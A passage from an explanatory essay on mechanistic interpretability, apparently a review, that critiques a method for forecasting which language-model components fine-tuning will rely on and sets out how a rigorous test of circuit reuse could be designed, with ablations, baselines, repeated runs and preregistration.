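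The paper doesn't report trying a simpler calculation, which is to set the model's weights to θ + KΔθ and compute each component's attribution score directly. The formula approximates those scores, because S is the slope of E. In a check on their shortcuts, Chen, Zhu and Wang also found that a rough estimate of one second derivative gave better circuits than computing it properly, so the method may work for reasons that the derivation doesn't capture.

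### The test on Mistral-7B

Chen, Zhu and Wang tested the forecast by fully fine-tuning Mistral-7B, listing the 50 components with the highest scores in the fine-tuned model, and counting how many of them each method had predicted. A component here is one weight matrix, so an attention head counts as several.

| Task | Pretrained model's own top 50 | Top 50 after the trial run | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
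| Continuing a repeated phrase | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Choosing a pronoun | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Mary-and-John sentences | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Naming a parameter in code | 24% | 22% | 28% |

The pretrained model's own circuit contains 9 to 12 of the 50 components, and the forecast contains 14 to 18. The forecast therefore correctly includes at least two components that the pretrained circuit misses on the code task, and at least nine on the pronoun task. Using the trial model directly works no better than using the pretrained one, so the improvement comes from the extrapolation. A version of the test on individual weights instead of whole matrices gave similar results (20% to 26% for the pretrained model and 30% to 34% for the forecast).

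They also ran each circuit alone and measured how far its predictions were from those of the reference circuit, on a scale where 0 means identical. The forecast circuit was closer than the pretrained one on all four tasks, with distances of 0.93 and 1.72 on the Mary-and-John sentences, for example. But on the code task, the trial model's circuit was nearly as close as the forecast (1.04 against 1.01), despite containing fewer of the right components.

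All of these overlaps are far above chance. Chen and colleagues put 3,000 to 3,500 components at nearly 80% of those in the model, which implies a total of about 4,000, so two random lists of 50 would share about 1%. But chance is a weak baseline, because some components matter for almost everything a model does. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five language models, using a refined version of the same kind of attribution score. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Switching off a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than switching off another task's circuit. In one model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers.

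On the same index, the forecast's best result is 0.22 (18 shared components out of 50). The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Li and Subramani counted whole heads and MLP layers and let each circuit take up a larger share of the network. Still, a forecaster might name a fair number of the 50 just by listing components that are active on every task. Chen, Zhu and Wang don't report how many of the 50 a circuit for an unrelated task would contain. The pretrained circuit is a partial control, because it should also contain these general-purpose components, and the forecast outperforms it every time.

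The more serious problem is that the reference is a single fully fine-tuned model per task, although the paper says that the end state of fine-tuning isn't unique and varies with the path and the random seed. A forecast that gets 36% of the top 50 is close to the best possible if two full runs would share only 40%, but it misses most of what could be predicted if they would share 90%. The paper has no repeated full runs, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth. Its robustness tests instead repeat the forecast with different trial data, seeds and values of K, and the resulting rankings correlate at 0.83 or more. Changing the seed of the main fine-tuning necessarily gave a correlation of 1.00, because the forecast is complete before that fine-tuning begins.

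Chen, Zhu and Wang also chose some of the forecast's settings by comparing its results with the fully fine-tuned model. To find a good range for K on each task, they tried values from 0 to 100 and looked at the overlap with that model. They chose the size of the trial run in the same way, using the Mary-and-John sentences, one of the four test tasks. A developer who needs a forecast would not yet have the fully fine-tuned model to compare against.

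This objection has a partial answer, because a developer could choose K from the model's initial accuracy alone. The best K was between about 10 and 80 for tasks the model could hardly do before fine-tuning, and below 10 for tasks it already did fairly well. Choosing K this way would give a genuine forecast on new tasks, but the pattern comes from the same tasks as the results. Chen, Zhu and Wang also trained a small network to choose K from the model's activations, again using overlap with the fully fine-tuned model as the training signal. They don't report training it on some tasks and testing it on others.

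Counting how many of the 50 components a forecast gets right also gives them all equal weight, though in the forecast scores the top ten account for nearly 90% of the total effect. A forecast that names 16 of the right 50 gets the same percentage whether it includes all ten of the components that matter most in the fine-tuned model or only a few of them.

Even a perfect list of important components wouldn't by itself predict reuse. A researcher could turn it into a prediction by counting how many of the 50 forecast components are also in the pretrained model's top 50, then check that count against the actual number in the first column of the table. Chen, Zhu and Wang don't make this comparison. The first column suggests that only about a fifth of the important matrices were in the top 50 before fine-tuning, even on the pronoun task, which the model could mostly do already. But a matrix that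 moves from 51st place to 49th counts as new, so this is weak evidence that the old mechanism is gone. At best it concerns grade 1, the survival of the same components.

### Whether accuracy can check the forecast

Chen, Zhu and Wang mainly want to use the forecast to guide fine-tuning. In one version, they fine-tune with LoRA and give larger added matrices to the components that the forecast ranks higher. They take improved accuracy in the guided model as a sign that the forecast was good.

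Their experiments on K show how little accuracy can reveal about this. On a task that asks whether a Boolean expression is true or false, they compared five ways of choosing K:

| Choice of K | Overlap with the reference top 50 | Accuracy after guided fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small network reading the first layer | 24% | 98.8% |
| One random value | 28% | 99.6% |
| Average over ten values | 30.4% | 100.0% |
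| Small network reading the middle layer | 32% | 99.7% |
| Small network reading the last layer | 34% | 99.9% |

The overlap ranges from 24% to 34%, a gap about as wide as the one between the pretrained circuit and the forecast in the main test, while accuracy stays between 98.8% and 100%. The worst forecast gives the lowest accuracy, but the best forecast doesn't give the highest. In a separate comparison, assigning the matrix sizes at random still gave 99.6%. Accuracy alone therefore could not distinguish a good forecast of the components from a random list.

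(The reference may itself be poor on this task. The paper gives two accuracies for training all the weights, 69.3% and 99.7%, in its two versions of the experiment. If the reference was the weaker model, a high overlap with it isn't clearly a virtue.)

Accuracy is more informative when the task is hard. On arithmetic, random sizes gave 76.4% accuracy, sizes based on the pretrained circuit gave 83.5%, and sizes based on the trial model gave 99.6%. The full forecast gave 100%, and its lead over the sizes based on the trial model grew as the sums got longer. These results are good evidence that the method finds useful places to train.

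Training a component can be useful even if the computation would have formed elsewhere in an unrestricted model. Components with larger added matrices can change more, so fine-tuning is more likely to build the new mechanism there. A forecast used to set the matrix sizes could therefore partly cause what it predicts. The overlaps don't test for this, because they come from models in which all the weights were free to change, while the accuracies come from guided ones. Researchers would have to search the guided models for circuits as well, including the models with randomly assigned sizes.

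## What a test against mechanistic outcomes would require

The test in *Beyond Static Interpretability* scores a forecast by how many components it shares with one fully fine-tuned model per task. To show that a predictor forecasts reuse, a researcher would need to measure a different outcome in many more models. That new test would work for LogME, few-shot performance or a forecast of the circuit, because its requirements depend on what reuse is, not on the predictor.

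| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| State the outcome as a grade of reuse | Two studies measure different things and call both reuse |
| Use many pairs of model and task, some matched on fine-tuned accuracy | The predictor succeeds only by forecasting accuracy |
| Intervene on the fine-tuned model | Inherited components are present but don't affect the answer |
| For grade 4, remove the pretrained circuit before fine-tuning, and random components for comparison | Any damage to a network can slow its learning |
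| Measure a chance level and a ceiling | An overlap of 30% could be nearly the best or nearly the worst possible |
| Include models with a known mechanism | Nobody can tell whether the measurement works |
| Fix the predictions in advance | The researcher adjusts the forecast to fit the result |

For grade 1, the survival of components, a workable outcome is the necessity score that Li and Subramani use, applied to the fine-tuned model:

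R = [Acc(random removed) − Acc(circuit removed)] / Acc(intact)

The circuit is the one found in the pretrained model, each Acc is an accuracy of the fine-tuned model, and the random set has the same number of attention heads and MLP layers as the circuit. Suppose the fine-tuned model names the receiver in 92% of our stories, but in only 50% without the circuit and 88% without the random components. Then R is (88 − 50)/92, or 0.41. Guessing between two names gives 50%, so dividing by the 42 points the model scores above guessing is clearer, and gives 0.90. The other grades need different interventions. Grade 2 needs them on single connections, grade 3 between the two models, and grade 4 before fine-tuning.

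### Why circuit overlap is a poor outcome

A researcher can measure circuit overlap by running the same search on the pretrained and fine-tuned models and counting what the two circuits share. This is convenient, but the count can be low even when the models use the same mechanism, and high even when they use different ones.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that low overlap can be misleading. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task in which the model must continue "A B C D … A B C" with D. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the copied words were, using four bands of word frequency and a mixture of all four. For each model in each of these five conditions, they searched for a circuit three times on fresh prompts, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes connections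 one at a time, as long as the model's output hardly changes.

In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37, barely lower than the 0.39 between two searches on the same band. When Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on a fresh sample of prompts from its own band, its accuracy stayed the same to within about 2%. Circuits for different bands also did the same job, since connections that the search had found for only one band raised accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

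Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If two connections can each carry the same information, the search can drop either one, and small differences between the prompts determine which. An overlap of 0.39 between a pretrained circuit and a fine-tuned one could therefore mean that the search found the same mechanism both times. To check, a researcher can run each circuit in the other's place, as Prakash and colleagues did with the box-tracking circuits.

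Such a check has to keep only the connections in the circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of every component in the circuit, which can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions gave about 12% accuracy on their own. When Makou and colleagues also kept the other outgoing connections of the same components, accuracy rose to about 97%. A fine-tuning study that made this mistake could attribute the model's accuracy to the pretrained circuit when it depends on connections outside that circuit.

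High overlap is hard to interpret because some components matter for almost everything a model does. Li and Subramani found that removing another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as removing its own. With a second search method, the difference was still only 5.4 percentage points, even though the six tasks were as different as addition and school science questions. A large overlap between a pretrained and a fine-tuned circuit may therefore show only that both models need the same general-purpose MLP layers.

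The two search methods' results also overlapped less on the same task (0.23) than one method's results did across two different tasks (0.56), so overlap here depended more on the search method than on the task.

Circuits made of individual neurons are more specific than circuits made of whole components, but less stable. The gap between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's rose to 27–29 points, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. Working with whole components, Li and Subramani removed only the parts of the addition circuit that another task's circuit lacked, and the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A researcher could therefore try leaving out the components that unrelated tasks also use, though the remaining components were not clearly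 specific on the other five tasks.

Even the rule for breaking ties can change the result. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs and compared the ten highest-scoring heads in different versions. Many heads had equal scores, and the overlap was high when the software always broke ties in the same order but fell sharply when it broke them at random.

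### Choosing the models and tasks

The usual image benchmark has 11 models, which is too few. With 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, compared with about 0.28 for 50 models. A study needs about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between a predictor and reuse, and about 85 if the true correlation is 0.3. These figures assume independent models, so 50 versions of one base model provide less evidence than 50 separately pretrained ones.

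Each model should also be fine-tuned on several tasks. Otherwise, a predictor could succeed in the way that the fixed ranking beat the transferability scores, by knowing which models reuse most in general. To rule this out, let R_mt be the reuse of model m on task t, and subtract what the averages already explain:

F_mt = R_mt − (model m's average) − (task t's average) + (overall average)

If a model's average reuse is 0.50, the task's average is 0.40 and the overall average is 0.45, we would expect reuse of 0.45 for that model on that task. If the measured value is 0.80, F is the difference, 0.35. A predictor that correlates with F contains some information about the fit between the model and the task.

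Some of the comparisons should be between models with nearly the same fine-tuned accuracy, because forecasting accuracy doesn't help tell them apart. A researcher could collect pairs of models whose accuracies are within half a point of each other but whose R clearly differs, and check whether the predictor gives the higher value to the model with more reuse. With 40 independent pairs, random guessing would get 20 right on average, and 26 or more only about 4% of the time.

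Pairs like this may be rare among publicly available models, but researchers can train them. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, small transformers learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout training, while others began with mostly one task. The paper compared only models that reached at least 90% accuracy on both tasks. Ablating the second attention layer reduced the accuracy of the models with balanced training to 52% on copying the first symbol and 43% on copying the last. In the other models, accuracy fell to 2% on the first symbol but stayed at 99% on the last. The paper matched these models before fine-tuning, so a test of reuse would have to match them again afterwards.

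The test should include some tasks that the pretrained mechanism doesn't help with. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, a concentrated addition circuit sped up learning of one new operation. On another, every network pretrained on addition learned more slowly than a network trained from scratch, taking 1,800 to 2,020 passes through the data instead of 1,200. If a study included only tasks where the mechanism helps, a predictor that always forecast a benefit would look accurate.

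### Interventions on the fine-tuned model

An ablation test needs to compare the circuit with several random sets of heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a paper on finding circuits of attention heads, reports that the OLMoE language model scored 4.8% on a test of copying from random text. Ablating a circuit of eight heads lowered the score to 0.3%, but ablating eight random heads also lowered it to 1.3%. In two other models, ablating random heads slightly raised the score. With only one random set, a researcher could easily overestimate or underestimate how much more the circuit matters than other heads.

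A researcher can also amplify a component and predict which way the behaviour will move. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, did this with heads that settle conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge, for instance when the prompt claims that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Amplifying the heads that favour the prompt should make a model follow the prompt more, and suppressing them should have the opposite effect. They tested six interventions on three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and all 36 results went in the predicted direction. In the base version of Gemma, suppressing five heads reduced how often the model followed the prompt by 83 percentage points, while suppressing random heads in the later layers had almost no effect.

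General damage to a network is unlikely to move its behaviour in opposite directions as predicted, so these results are good evidence that the heads are causally important both before and after tuning. However, the 36 results aren't independent, because they come from a few groups of heads in related models. Pandere and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they put the probability of a chance result at 1 in 2³⁶.

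### Removing the circuit before fine-tuning

Testing whether a circuit helped the model learn requires the experiment described for grade 4, because the experiments above can't show this. That experiment resets the circuit in one copy of the pretrained model and matching random components in another, then compares the two copies' accuracy at several points during fine-tuning.

Fittschen and colleagues also did the reverse, copying parts of a network pretrained on English into a network with random weights. Copying the bottom layer and the six heads of the induction circuit recovered 79% of the benefit of pretraining, compared with 37% for the bottom layer and six random heads.

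The six heads recovered only 15% without the bottom layer, because they rely on a signal from it. A researcher who left out that layer would have wrongly concluded that the circuit was of little use. Before transplanting a circuit, researchers should therefore check that it works with the rest of the network switched off.

### A chance level and a ceiling

Suppose a model has 2,000 components, and we list the 50 that matter most for a task before and after fine-tuning. Two random lists of 50 would share 50 × 50/2,000 = 1.25 components on average, or 2.5% of each list. We fine-tune the same pretrained model five times, changing the order of the examples and the other random choices. Suppose two of the resulting lists share 60% of their components on average, across all pairs. Suppose also that the pretrained list shares 30%, or 15 components, with a typical fine-tuned list.

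To put the 30% in context, we can rescale it so that chance is 0 and the ceiling is 1:

(observed − chance) / (ceiling − chance) = (30 − 2.5) / (60 − 2.5) = 0.48

The 15 shared components can't be a coincidence, since chance would give one or two. But the fine-tuned models overlap with one another twice as much as they overlap with the pretrained model. Fine-tuning has therefore made changes that recur from run to run, and the search isn't the only reason the overlap is below 100%.

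Random lists are too low a baseline because every task uses some of the same components. If the pretrained model's list for an unrelated task shared 20% with the fine-tuned lists, 20% would be a better zero point, and the result would be (30 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.25. About ten of the 15 shared components would not be specific to this task.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters when comparing the main directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights. In the small language model SmolLM2, random directions overlapped by 0.02. The directions from two fine-tuning runs overlapped by 0.12 to 0.13 when the runs used different data, and by 0.34 to 0.51 when they used the same data with different random seeds. Against the random baseline, an overlap of 0.12 would look like agreement specific to those two runs, but the paper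 attributes it to directions common to fine-tuning in general.

A ceiling of 60% on the overlap is realistic. Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard index of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their entries, so repeated searches by Makou and colleagues shared about 89% of their connections in the smallest Pythia model and 56% in the largest, without any fine-tuning. To separate variation between searches from changes caused by fine-tuning, a researcher should also repeat the search on a single fine-tuned model.

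A forecast can score higher than the 60% overlap between runs. Suppose the same 50 components each appear on the list in 77% of runs, and the remaining places go to different components each time. Two runs then share about 60% of their listed components, since 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.6, but a forecast that names those 50 components gets 77% right on average. In general, if two runs share a fraction p on average, the best possible forecast gets between p and √p.

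Even a good rescaled overlap doesn't show how much the shared components contribute to accuracy. To measure that, we would have to ablate the 15 shared components in the fine-tuned model and compare the result with ablating several random sets of 15. If accuracy fell from 92% to 55% without the shared components but only to 90% without the random ones, the fine-tuned model would depend heavily on the inherited components, despite the modest overlap. If accuracy fell to 90% in both cases, the shared components would matter little, unless other components had compensated for their loss.

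### Models with a known mechanism

Any measure of reuse can be checked against two controls that take little compute. It should be high for a model fine-tuned by linear probing, which has to use pretrained features, and near zero for a model trained from random weights, which has none to reuse. Passing this test doesn't show that the measure works for ordinary fine-tuning, where models lie between these extremes.

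Makou and colleagues built a harder control to check that their method could detect different mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first symbol of the prompt selects one of two rules. Under one rule, the model looks up the answer earlier in the prompt, and under the other it ignores the prompt and uses a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, direct ablations confirmed that the first rule depended on attention heads and the second on MLP layers.

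The circuit search then had to find this difference by itself. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules and 0.14 expected by chance. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. All six models met the criteria that Makou and colleagues had set in advance, so the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models with two very different rules.

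To adapt the test to fine-tuning, a researcher could pretrain small models on the lookup rule, then fine-tune some on new lookup problems and others on a memorised table. The researcher could then use direct ablations to confirm which mechanism each model used, and check whether R was high for the first group and low for the second.

Researchers can also write the mechanism into the weights by hand. Fittschen and colleagues built an induction circuit in an otherwise random network, without copying any trained weights. After 30 million words of training, it did as well as the network pretrained on English, with a perplexity of 70.5 against 70.9. Because they had designed the circuit, they knew the benefit didn't come from prior knowledge of English. Networks like this would be a good test for a predictor, because the researcher knows exactly which useful mechanism is present before training.

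### Fixing the predictions in advance

Before looking at the fine-tuned models, the researcher should publish the predictor's formula and settings, the pretrained checkpoint, the method for finding circuits, what each head is supposed to do, and how large R must be to count as reuse. Any setting that depends on fine-tuned results must be chosen on one group of tasks and tested on another, so that the predictor isn't tested on the same outcomes used to set it.

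Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. Eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same before and after tuning. The connections overlapped by 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen, so the result for connections was ambiguous in two of the three models. Without fixed thresholds, they could easily have described the connections in all three as preserved.

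The study meets several of the requirements, including causal tests with random controls. But it used publicly released models, with one tuned version of each, so it didn't estimate a ceiling from repeated tuning runs or remove the circuit before tuning. It also didn't test a predictor.

### Models A and B under the test

Models A and B both name the receiver correctly in 92% of our stories, but only A relies on its pretrained circuit. These are the results we might expect:

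| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Overlap with the pretrained list of 50 | Perhaps 30% | Perhaps 30% |
| Accuracy after ablating the pretrained circuit | About 50% | About 92% |
| Accuracy after ablating random components | About 88% | About 88% |
| Answer after patching the circuit from a story with the names swapped | Changes to the other name | Stays the same |
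| Accuracy during fine-tuning if the circuit was reset first | Probably lower at first | Could go either way |

Accuracy can't distinguish the two models. Overlap may not either, because B could share general-purpose components with its pretrained version, and the search for A's circuit could miss some inherited components. Ablating the old circuit does distinguish them, and patching checks whether backup heads in B are masking its dependence on that circuit.

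Resetting the circuit before fine-tuning doesn't reliably distinguish A from B. The old circuit might have helped B learn its new computation and then become unnecessary. A might quickly rebuild the circuit after a reset and still finish at 92%.

### The cost of the test

This test takes much more compute than fine-tuning each model once. Suppose a study has 40 pretrained models and one task. Each model might need three ordinary fine-tunings, three after resetting the circuit, and five after resetting different random components, for a total of 440 fine-tunings. A developer who just wanted the best model would need only 40, one per model, and could then compare their accuracy.

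The objection is decisive for that developer. But researchers need to run the test only once to find out whether a predictor works, just as they fine-tune every model in a benchmark to test a transferability score. If the predictor passes, others can use it without repeating the test.

The study can also be smaller if the question is only what the finished model uses. The eight fine-tunings per model that follow a reset are then unnecessary, which leaves 120 fine-tunings, and computing R takes one circuit search per pretrained model. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours on a single GPU for 75 circuits, or roughly ten hours each, so 40 searches on models of that size would take about 400 hours.

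Faster searches exist, but they can find much worse circuits. In the Pythia models above 160 million parameters, circuits from a faster, gradient-based method recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from the slower search recovered 79% to 99%. Using the faster method could therefore make R meaningless.

The more serious limitation is that this test is practical only for models with about a billion parameters, and a predictor that works for those may fail for models hundreds of times larger. Testing a few larger models would help, but it wouldn't provide enough data to estimate a correlation.

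### Whether reuse has a single true answer

If one model can have many circuits for the same behaviour, there may be no fact about whether a fine-tuned model uses "the" pretrained mechanism. This objection is right about yes-or-no claims. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids drawing a boundary around a circuit by giving every connection e a score:

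c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

where L measures performance. Two circuits count as equivalent if the rank correlation between their scores exceeds a chosen threshold. Sun applied this to addition in the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 64 kinds of problem that differed in the number of digits. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 belonged to a single family of circuits. At 0.6 there were about five families, and near 1 almost every kind of problem had its own. Whether the model uses the same circuit for two problems therefore depends on the threshold, but the correlation itself doesn't.

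Another approach compares two networks without identifying a circuit's steps. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from the idea that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour, then check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If both networks use the same algorithm, the answer should be yes about half the time. With two such comparisons in each of n rounds, and s the number of times the answer is yes, their score is

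congruity = 1 − | s/n − 1 |

The score is 1 if the answer is yes half the time, and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

The test used 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and all were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. So networks with nearly equal accuracy can have different mechanisms, and some pairs of mechanisms are more alike than others.

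On the Mary-and-John sentences, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This result agrees with earlier circuit studies but isn't fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which parts they could change. A fine-tuned model also starts from the pretrained model's weights, so the two may have similar representations even if they compute the answer differently. Researchers would have to test the method on fine-tuned models with known mechanisms before relying on it.

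Reuse can still be a usable outcome if the researcher defines it by a particular intervention. For example, a researcher can measure how much more accuracy a model loses without 50 components found by a search than without 50 random ones, although a different search or kind of ablation may give another number. A predictor needs only the ordering of the models to be stable across such choices. Some evidence suggests that orderings can be more stable than the circuits themselves. The overlaps in Sheng and Fu changed with the method of comparison, but repeated searches agreed about which training conditions led to relatively larger circuits.

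A study can check whether the choice of method matters by computing R in several reasonable ways and comparing the model rankings. If Kendall's tau between the rankings is 0.9, the choice makes little difference. If tau is only 0.2, a predictor can't agree closely with all the rankings, so the researcher can claim only that it forecasts one particular measure.
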